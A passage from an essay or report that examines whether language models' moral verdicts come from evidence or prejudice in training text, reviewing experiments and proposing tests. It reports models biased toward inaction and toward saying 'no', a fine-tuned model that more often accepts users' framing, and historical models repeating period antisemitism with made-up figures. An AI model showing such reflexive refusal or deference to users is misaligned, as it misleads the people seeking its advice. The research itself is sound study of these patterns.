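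Alizadeh and colleagues applied this method to four base models. On 2,024 everyday judgments from the Norm Bank collection, each model's labels matched people's verdicts at least 81% of the time. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, had been barely better than chance with ordinary prompting. The table gives results for that model and one from another company on two kinds of question from ETHICS, with 1,024 cases of each kind to label.

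| Kind of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Lowest possible agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an everyday action is wrong | 86% | 96% | 82% |
| Which of two experiences is more pleasant | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The last column follows from the other two. If one model matches people's verdicts on 86% of cases and the other on 96%, both must match on at least 82%, and so agree with each other at least that often. Pretraining alone can therefore lead models from rival companies to agree often about everyday wrongdoing. For comparisons of pleasure, the scores guarantee very little agreement.

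ETHICS has been public since 2020, so the models may have been trained on some of its answers. A more basic limit is that the method selects for coherence, and a society that approved of slavery could have produced writing in which verdicts were just as easy to predict from one another. In a test on whether different groups have or should have various human rights, the method reduced the average error rate from 12% to 4%, which suggests that equal rights is the more coherent pattern in these models' training data. The result doesn't show whether that pattern came from argument and experience or from fashion.

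Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied the internal workings of seven base models and their post-trained versions. A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers. To find how a model represents loyalty, for example, they averaged the lists for scenes about loyalty and subtracted the average for other scenes. The difference gives a direction that represents loyalty inside the model. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about loyalty scored higher in this direction than posts without a moral theme.

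They did in every base model, and so did posts about care, fairness, authority and sanctity. Some of the differences were small. The lower bound on how often a labelled post outscored a comparison post was slightly above 55%, where chance would give 50%. But the directions do affect moral answers. When Yu and colleagues pushed a model's numbers along one of them while it answered a questionnaire, its answers shifted as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

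Post-training then sharpened the representation of care in the smaller Llama model and of sanctity in Mistral's model, weakened all five representations in the smallest Qwen model, and hardly changed the larger Llama model. This is evidence that post-training doesn't always make models more alike.

These directions represent what a text is about, not whether the behaviour in it is acceptable. Two people can both recognise a theft and still disagree about whether it was wrong. The study therefore supports the idea that models learn to detect the same moral concerns from human writing, but not that they learn to give those concerns the same weight. It also doesn't measure whether the post-trained models agreed with one another more often than their base versions did, which would test more directly whether post-training is a common cause.

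### Tracing moral answers to training text

Outsiders can't search the training text of most commercial models, but OLMo 2's developers published its training text. Farid and colleagues used a search tool to find word-for-word matches between that text and 26,382 of the model's English answers to moral questions.

Only about 3% of the wording in the model's answers matched its training text. Matches were more common in the reasoning than in the final verdict, and about as common in answers that disagreed with human verdicts as in those that agreed. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from its training text rather than copying moral judgments from it.

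The search result is good evidence that the model didn't copy whole passages, but it doesn't show whether the text influenced the model. A pupil who learned everything she knows about the French Revolution from one textbook can describe it in her own words. The model could likewise paraphrase an eyewitness's report or a prejudice, and the search would find neither.

About 96% of the documents that matched English answers came from pretraining, and 3% from post-training. Pretraining text makes up nearly all of what the model learned from, so we would expect it to supply most of the matches even if post-training had decided every verdict. These shares therefore don't show that pretraining matters far more. Farid and colleagues also acknowledge that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer.

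Farid and colleagues also found that answers in different languages matched different sources. About 89% of the web pages matching Chinese answers were in Chinese, and 85% of those matching Spanish answers were in Spanish. Yet the models' explanations were often similar across languages. In five of the six languages, the models most often judged actions by their consequences. The exception was Hindi, in which they most often judged actions by duties. The researchers infer that similar moral reasoning can emerge from quite different texts.

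If so, that would matter because agreement between separate bodies of writing is better evidence than agreement within one. But the explanations analysed came from a Qwen model, while the matches came from OLMo 2. Even within one model, the languages aren't separate witnesses, because a model that has learned from English writing to judge actions by their consequences can do the same when it answers in Russian.

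### Post-training, borrowed answers and architecture

Post-training can change moral answers. After Alizadeh and colleagues trained models on people's verdicts, the models matched people's verdicts on new cases more often. We would also expect the groups that Kirgis found if each company's post-training changed its models' answers in a different way. But companies also choose their own pretraining text, and Kirgis says he can't determine from his study which stage produced the differences.

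Kirgis suggests, as a hypothesis to investigate, that a shared training aim could lead models to shared verdicts. Scenes about loyalty often set it against honesty, and developers train their models to be honest. A model might therefore give little weight to an employee's duty to keep quiet about his company's bad year. If several companies trained for honesty, their models would all rate disloyalty as less serious, even if the writing they learned from did not.

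None of this shows how much rival companies use the same raters. If they do, their models could agree because of those raters' particular opinions. If they use different raters but give them similar instructions, the models could agree because of the instructions.

Moral verdicts can also pass from one program to another. In another experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues used their method to label 4,000 moral judgments without human help and trained a scoring program on the results. That program labelled the rest of a collection of about 199,000 examples, and the researchers trained a final scoring program on all these labels. The final program matched people's verdicts between 71% and 75% of the time, close to the rate for a program trained on human labels. The researchers then used it to train a chat assistant. This shows that a developer could pass on moral verdicts this way, but not how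 much of the agreement between commercial models arose from it.

Architecture seems less important, at least among models in use today. The study by Machidon and colleagues included GaMS, a Slovene family of models based on Google's Gemma. The larger Gemma model matched the human majority on 86% of all cases and 89% of those about excuses, while the GaMS model of the same size matched it on 80% and 74%. Related models can therefore give different verdicts after different training. But all the models in these studies are variants of one design, the transformer, so comparing them can't show how a very different kind of program would answer.

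### What a second agreeing model adds

Suppose one model answers that breaking a promise for convenience is wrong, and a second model gives the same answer. The second answer makes it less likely that the first model misread what people have written, just as a second villager's report made it less likely that the first villager had misread the ferryman's logbook. How much less likely depends on whether the same bias could have misled both models.

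As a rough example, suppose we start with even odds that human writing on balance supports some moral claim. Each model reads the writing correctly 90% of the time, and the writing supports the right side of such questions 75% of the time. In the first two rows of the table, the models misread the writing independently of each other. In the last two rows, both developers have trained their models to say yes on one question in five, regardless of what the writing supports or whether the claim is true.

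| Models that say yes | Probability that the writing supports the claim | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One, separate mistakes | 90% | 70% |
| Two, separate mistakes | 99% | 74% |
| One, shared training aim | 77% | 63% |
| Two, shared training aim | 80% | 65% |

When the models make mistakes independently, a second model's agreement makes it almost certain that the writing supports the claim, but raises the probability that the claim is true by only four percentage points. However many models agree, that probability can't exceed 75%, the limit set by the writing. When the models share a training aim, a second model's agreement adds little to either probability, and a third's would slightly lower both, because the more models agree, the more likely it is that their training explains the agreement.

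In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, a council of several models came closer to people's judgments than any single model did, but it reduced the average gap only from 25 percentage points to 22. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the council's gap was still about 30 points. The council therefore could not correct most of the models' errors about what people think.

In the example, the developers' aim also counts as a shared bias, which may be unfair to them. If a developer came to reject slavery by listening to the people it harmed, she adds evidence when she trains a model to reject an argument for it, even one that many old books support. Models trained to the same aim could then be more reliable than most of the writing they learned from. However many of them agreed, though, their agreement would count as only one piece of evidence that the developer was right.

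A language model might be right about moral questions that most writers got wrong, if it could assess the testimony and arguments that human moral text contains alongside verdicts. More capable models might then move away from average opinion, as Kirgis found. But we would also see this shift if companies were getting better at training their models towards the same values.

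## Tests that could separate moral evidence from moral prejudice

To find out whether language models learned their moral verdicts from evidence or from prejudice, we have to change something in the questions or the training text and see whether the verdicts change, or compare what models learn with facts we can check. Collecting more verdicts won't show which it was.

Models' moral verdicts should depend on what human moral text reports and argues if that text acts on them mainly as shared evidence, and on which opinions writers happened to repeat if it acts mainly as shared bias. Researchers already have results from rewording moral questions and from comparing what programs learn from text with known facts. Training a model only on text from before a moral change, or on text with the moral verdicts removed, would be more ambitious, but both tests are still proposals.

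### Changing what should not matter

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses the following example to describe how language models answer. You are on an important call when your roommate runs into serious trouble. One question asks whether you leave the call to help, and another asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. Anyone who answers "no" to both contradicts herself.

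One test gives a model the same case many times, changing only details that nobody considers morally relevant, such as whether "yes" means helping, which option comes first, or how the options are labelled. A verdict that depends on the case should stay the same, while one that comes from a habit of answering will change with these details. But a prejudice about the subject should also survive the changes, since someone who thinks all tanners cheat will say so however we ask. Failing the test therefore discredits some of a model's verdicts, but passing it is only weak evidence in their favour.

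Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) ran four studies of this kind, reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chat version of Llama 3.1 the same 22 problems as 285 Americans. In dilemmas such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models favoured doing nothing more often than the people did. The models also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse a model's recommendation. Dolan (2025) describes the studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

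Both biases persisted when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas for 474 new participants and when they used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. On the Reddit cases, 404 Media reports, people's answers to opposite versions of a question differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Suppose a model habitually answers "no" to 30% of questions regardless of content, and answers the rest correctly 80% of the time. A "yes" from this model has a likelihood ratio of 4, but a "no" has a ratio of only about 2. Asking each question along with its negation exposes the habit, because the model then answers "no" to both. If we discard those answers, the ratio for the remaining ones is 4 for both "yes" and "no". But this doesn't remove any prejudice in the answers we keep.

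In their last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which the models' preferences for inaction and for answering "no" arose. The chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly. The version with only pretraining did not, and neither did a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases came from post-training rather than from human moral text, although the evidence covers only one family of models. Human writing could have supplied some of the preference for inaction, since people have it too, but the human participants showed no comparable preference for "no".

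The preference for inaction is also a less clear-cut failure. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25% of the time when they only had to carry on as before. Many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it, so they would deny that the difference between acting and not acting is always irrelevant. Similarly, *A moral Turing test* reports that GPT-3.5, like people, departed from utilitarian standards depending on how a scenario was framed. A utilitarian will call that an error, but others may think the framing brought out something important.

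Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could shift when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", a change with no moral relevance. They conclude that some earlier claims about models' moral judgments no longer stand. Some of the agreement between models might also come from shared preferences for particular labels, like the preferences for answer letters that Ali found.

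A model can also pass this test without judging any better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for the quality of its moral arguments. Its verdicts became more stable under reordering, but it also accepted users' framing more often and identified the morals of fables less accurately. The fable test allows only one correct moral per fable, so its answer key is open to dispute. Still, two people on opposite sides of a quarrel could each get confident support from such a model, and reordering the options would not reveal the problem.

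### Training on text from before a moral change

In the imagined society where 500 free adults and 10 enslaved people wrote, 88% of the writers approved of slavery. A model trained on their books could repeat the majority view. It could also use the ten accounts and the slaveholders' own records of sales and punishments to work out what slavery did to people, and then condemn slavery. To test which a model does, researchers could train it only on text from before a moral change and see whether the facts and arguments in that text lead it to reject the verdicts that most of the writers held.

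If the text works as evidence, the model's verdicts should move towards the later view, especially after we ask it to consider the testimony. If it works as prejudice, the verdicts should stay close to the authors' own views or move in no consistent direction. A good test would also include moral causes that people later abandoned, such as the American ban on alcohol. If the model anticipated those just as readily, it would be extending trends rather than weighing evidence.

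*ProgressGym* (2024) was an early project with a related aim, called progress alignment. It collected nine centuries of text and produced 18 historical models, in the hope that AI systems could continue moral progress instead of entrenching the errors of the present. But its models are versions of Llama fine-tuned on text from particular centuries, and Llama had already been trained on text about abolition. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on period text could produce output that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from authentic writing.

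Researchers have since trained models from scratch on historical text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one trained on text from before the First World War. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) is a Classical Chinese model, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a group of Polish models trained on text from before 1918.

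The two Polish models reproduced the antisemitism of their sources when prompted with a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model's continuation featured a stock figure of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model's continuation resembled a demographic analysis, with made-up population figures that contradicted each other. A neutral prompt about news from Warsaw produced a birth notice with no ethnic subject.

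These are single samples, and the prompt named the topic. They also don't show that the training text lacked evidence against the prejudice, because the models were asked to continue a newspaper column in the style of the period, and they did. Historians may want this behavior. According to Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, teams in Zurich and Mannheim are training such models partly to reconstruct what people once believed. A model built for that purpose should keep to the views in its training text, but the moral test needs a model that can depart from them.

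*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used a method that could be adapted for the test. It turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into sentences for talkie to complete. One began with a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household, and the model had to supply a verdict and a reason. The 240 participants tried to predict the completions of either talkie or a modern model. The experiment measured how making these predictions changed people's view of the past, not whether talkie went beyond its sources. But asking for a reason as well as a verdict would help show whether a surprising verdict rested on testimony in the training text.

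A test could appear to succeed only because the model had absorbed later knowledge. Despite filtering, talkie knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so it could also have picked up modern ideas about human rights. Its post-training is another modern influence. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse using old books such as etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. If talkie condemned something that the writers of its historical texts accepted, the condemnation might have come from Claude. Luo and colleagues restrict their training answers to the vocabulary of historical sources, which keeps out modern words but not necessarily modern values.

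We could get around this by testing the model before post-training. Levine and colleagues measured how improbable later historical events were under their model. We could similarly give an untuned model a page of testimony and measure whether it assigns a higher probability to "this was wrong" than to "this was right" as the continuation, then repeat the measurement without the testimony.

Failures can mislead too, because historical models are still weak. When Levine and colleagues gave their models example computer programs, the only correct programs the models wrote were single lines or small changes to an example. One success required only replacing a plus sign with a minus. A model at that level might repeat the verdicts of 1930 because it can't weigh evidence, even if the evidence is there. Poor transcription also holds these models back. In one experiment, a model trained on raw machine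 transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

The training text may also lack the testimony a test needs. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* says that the characters talkie produces are mostly well-off, literate people such as physicians, journalists and gentlemen, with a surprising emphasis on London. It adds that the printed record excluded many women. If a model trained on such text produced no objections to the position of women, we couldn't tell whether human testimony is weak evidence or whether the training text contained too little of it.

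Someone could run the test forwards by asking a current model which present norms might be mistaken, and then waiting. *Token and Taboo* raises the worry that training models to be harmless by current norms may make them less able to question those norms. If so, a model might defend today's views because of its post-training rather than because the evidence supports them.

### Removing the verdicts

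We also propose deleting moral opinions from the training text instead of waiting for opinions to change over time. We would remove sentences that call an action or practice right or wrong, keep descriptions of what happened to people, train a model on the remaining text, and see which of the deleted verdicts it still reaches.

We could train a model on text that keeps what people reported about slavery but leaves out their verdicts on it. If models' verdicts come from the reports, this model should still condemn slavery. If models only repeat verdicts, its answers should become erratic or follow whatever other cues remain. To check that the reports made the difference, we would also need to train one model on the verdicts without the reports, and another on text from which we had deleted the same amount at random.

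In a related study, Alizadeh and colleagues elicited moral judgments from base models without using human labels, but the models had already read many human verdicts in pretraining. One part of the study compared statements that a group has some right with statements that it should have it, covering 38 rights and 213 descriptions of people. All the models made fewer errors with "should". This suggests that they can distinguish what people believe ought to happen from what does happen. However, some of the supposed errors with "has" may have been accurate, since poor people in many places do not in practice have all of these rights.

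A model that had never seen "wrong" used in a moral sense couldn't classify slavery as wrong until we taught it the word from a few examples, and those examples could already imply the answer. If we taught it that theft and assault are wrong, it might infer that hurting people is wrong and apply the word to slavery on that basis. The verdict would then depend on both the reports and a moral premise we had supplied. Training several models with examples from people of very different moral outlooks would show how much the verdict depends on the choice of examples. A verdict against slavery would be more impressive if a model reached it even when a slaveholder had picked the examples.

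It may also be impossible to delete every verdict. "Murder", "thief" and "cruel" each describe and condemn. A writer who records every whipping, or leaves them all out, conveys a judgment without stating one. Removing sentences about shame or gratitude would also remove part of the account of what happened to people.

Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, give another reason to doubt that a filter would work. They estimated how strongly people associated thousands of concepts with morality at different times, and compared these estimates with how often the concepts appeared near moral words. The overall correlation was moderate, at 0.53, but they found no clear relationship among 135 diseases and 54 political figures. If a concept can have moral associations without appearing near moral words,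 a filter that deletes those words could leave much of the prejudice in place.

### Checking the same text against an answer key

Models also learn many things from human writing that we can check against known answers. This test uses those things to look for the conditions under which the writing leads models to the truth. What models learn should match the facts if the writing is mostly evidence, but if it is mostly prejudice, their errors should favour the groups that did most of the writing or had most of the power.

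Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published the best-known early result in 2017. They used a program that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of web pages. An occupation's closeness to words such as "she" and "woman" had a correlation of about 0.9 with the share of women who worked in it, according to American labour statistics. Names common among white Americans were also closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were.

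The text had therefore supplied both an accurate statistic and a prejudice, and we could not tell from the numbers alone which was which. Caliskan and colleagues could confirm the occupational pattern because they had counts of workers to check it against. But a true statistic can have an unjust cause. If a profession excludes women, a model will correctly learn that few women work in it, but we would be wrong to conclude that few women should.

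More recently, Ramezani and colleagues applied the idea to moral associations, which they reconstructed from about 400 million words of American writing from the 1850s to the 2000s. They compared the results with the words that people gave in association experiments between 2011 and 2018. The correlation was about 0.67, both for how strongly people linked a concept with morality and for how positive the link was. This is good evidence that writing preserves information about people's moral attitudes. It doesn't show that the attitudes were right, because the experiments used for comparison also recorded attitudes.

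The same study found that writers associated the losing sides in international conflicts with more negative moral words than the winning sides. The difference was small, and a statistical model using moral associations and general sentiment identified the winner 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Winning a war doesn't make a country right, so we would expect this pattern if power influences moral writing. But if aggressors lose more often than their victims, some of the blame is deserved. To separate the two effects, we would need to know who was in the right.

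Surveys can also be used to check a model's answers about what people value. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes a study that tested whether AI systems stereotype the moral values of different cultural groups. Such studies can show that a model misrepresents Egyptians, for example, but a model could describe every society's values perfectly and still be unable to determine which of them to accept.

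A more useful test would ask about facts that bear directly on a moral dispute and that writers had an interest in getting wrong. For example, we could ask a model trained only on old text whether enslaved people were content, or whether women could cope with university. If it gave the right answers because it had relied on the accounts of people who escaped slavery rather than those of planters, we would have some reason to trust it on related moral questions. As with Mersenne's primes, though, a good record on one set of questions might not carry over to another, since a model could describe exactly how much someone suffered and still be wrong about whether the suffering was justified.

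### Combining two results

No single test is decisive, so it would help to combine several. Suppose we start with even odds that human moral text works mainly as evidence on questions like slavery. We train one model on text from before abolition and another on text without verdicts. Nobody has run either test, so the numbers here are illustrative. We give each model a 60% chance of condemning slavery if the text works as evidence and a 20% chance if it works as prejudice. One condemnation then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the results are independent given how the text works, two condemnations have a combined ratio of 9, which raises the probability that the text works as evidence from 50% to 90%.

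Now suppose that both teams used the same modern model to rate their models' answers, as Levine and colleagues did with Claude. We think there is a 20% chance that this influence alone would make both models condemn slavery, whatever they had learned from the text. The calculation for two condemnations becomes:

- Probability if the text works as evidence: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.488
- Probability if it works as prejudice: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.232

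The ratio falls from 9 to 2.1. The table compares this with a case in which each test has an independent 20% chance of such a flaw.

| Possible flaw | One model condemns slavery | Both condemn it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 (75%) | 9 (90%) |
| Separate flaws | 1.9 (65%) | 3.6 (78%) |
| One shared flaw | 1.9 (65%) | 2.1 (68%) |

If the tests could share a flaw, a second success adds almost no evidence, because it also makes the flaw more likely. If one model condemned slavery and the other did not, we would at least know that the flaw was absent, and the ratio would be 1.5. As with witnesses, agreement among tests is stronger evidence if different teams run them with different texts and different methods of post-training.

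### Do the tests assume their own answers?

The example counted condemning slavery as a success, but someone who thought slavery was acceptable would take the same result as a sign that the models had gone wrong. To design these tests, we have to decide which features of a question are irrelevant and which changes of opinion were improvements. Both decisions seem to require the kind of moral judgment that the tests are supposed to assess.

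In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) has a sceptic object that people raised in Sparta or on a Virginia plantation would have thought the values of their own time closer to the truth than ours. An essay in The Philosopher similarly asks how we can be sure we know that slavery is wrong, when reflective people with much the same emotions as ours once thought it acceptable. It adds that moral opinions have often changed in ways nobody foresaw.

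Before using either model, the participants in Yakura and colleagues' study said that people a hundred years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do now. Participants who then worked with talkie lowered their average rating of people from that time from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while those who worked with the modern model lowered it only from 5.54 to 5.39. The participants who used talkie presumably disliked some of its verdicts, which fits the sceptic's point that people judge old views by their own once they know more about them.

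Even the test on wording isn't entirely reliable. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that deciding which cognitive biases a model should keep is itself an ethical choice, since people often use such shortcuts successfully. For example, some people would remove the preference for inaction as a bias, while others would keep it as a principle.

The best reply is that the tests need some moral assumptions, but only modest ones that people on both sides of a dispute already share. Almost everyone agrees that an act doesn't become wrong because we label it "(B)". Defenders of slavery who claimed that enslaved people were content treated contentment as relevant. We can hold them to that assumption and check whether enslaved people were in fact content, without first assuming that slavery was wrong. Some tests have to assume more than others, however.

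| Test | What it assumes | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | Labels and phrasing don't affect what is right | Hardly anyone, if we leave out disputed features such as inaction |
| Text from before a moral change | The later view is better | Anyone who prefers the earlier view |
| Removing verdicts | What happens to people bears on what is right | People who think that only commands or customs matter |
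| Checking related facts | Factual errors make moral judgments less reliable | Few people, though they may disagree about which facts matter |

We could weaken the assumption behind the historical test by not calling any change an improvement. We would train models on text from several traditions and test whether more testimony moved their verdicts in the same direction. Schwitzgebel proposes a comparable test for societies. He imagines scoring each culture from −1 to +1 on 26 values. If values drift at random, there should be no lasting trends and no values that societies find hard to abandon. If societies slowly approach moral truth, cultures that start far apart should move towards the same values and tend to keep them.

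This is also only a proposal, and it doesn't require us to say in advance which values are correct. But a common direction could have a cause other than truth, such as conquest or self-interest, as Hassan argued about the convergence we already see. Models from several traditions could likewise move in the same direction because their developers gave them the same post-training.

The reply also leaves open whether the shared assumptions are true. People could share a moral illusion as widely as they share the illusion that the moon is larger near the horizon. The assumptions needed for the more interesting tests were also not always shared. Courts in the slave states refused to hear enslaved people testify against white people, so a slaveholder could have objected to giving their accounts any weight. We have good reasons to reject that objection, including evidence that the excluded witnesses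 told the truth about the things we can check. But whether their suffering should count as much as anyone else's is a moral question, and it was part of the dispute between the two sides.

### Moral truth and attitudes shared on reflection

If the models passed every test, they would give the same verdicts however we phrased the questions, go beyond the moral views in old books, condemn slavery without having read any verdicts on it, and be accurate about related facts. We would then have strong evidence that their judgments depended on what happens to people and not on repeated opinion.

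A successful result would still not show whether slavery is wrong independently of what anyone thinks. Perhaps all humans share attitudes, such as concern for others' suffering, that would lead them to oppose slavery once they knew the facts and had thought them over. Human writing would contain those attitudes along with the facts, and a model that learned from it could reach the same verdict. Every successful result would then be about as likely on this view as on moral realism, so it would provide little evidence for one over the other.

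Suppose we initially assign a 50% probability to prejudice, 25% to independent moral truth and 25% to attitudes shared on reflection. Test results that are nine times as likely under either of the other two explanations as under prejudice would reduce the probability of prejudice to 10%, but would leave the other two equal, at 45% each.

To separate moral evidence from moral prejudice, we would need a case in which they lead to different judgments, such as a moral truth that people would reject however well informed and reflective they were. We could not recognise such a truth, because we identify moral truths by reflecting on them. Agreement from a reasoner that had learned nothing from people would be more informative, but all four tests use human text. Even such a reasoner might value cooperation for the same practical reasons that people do.
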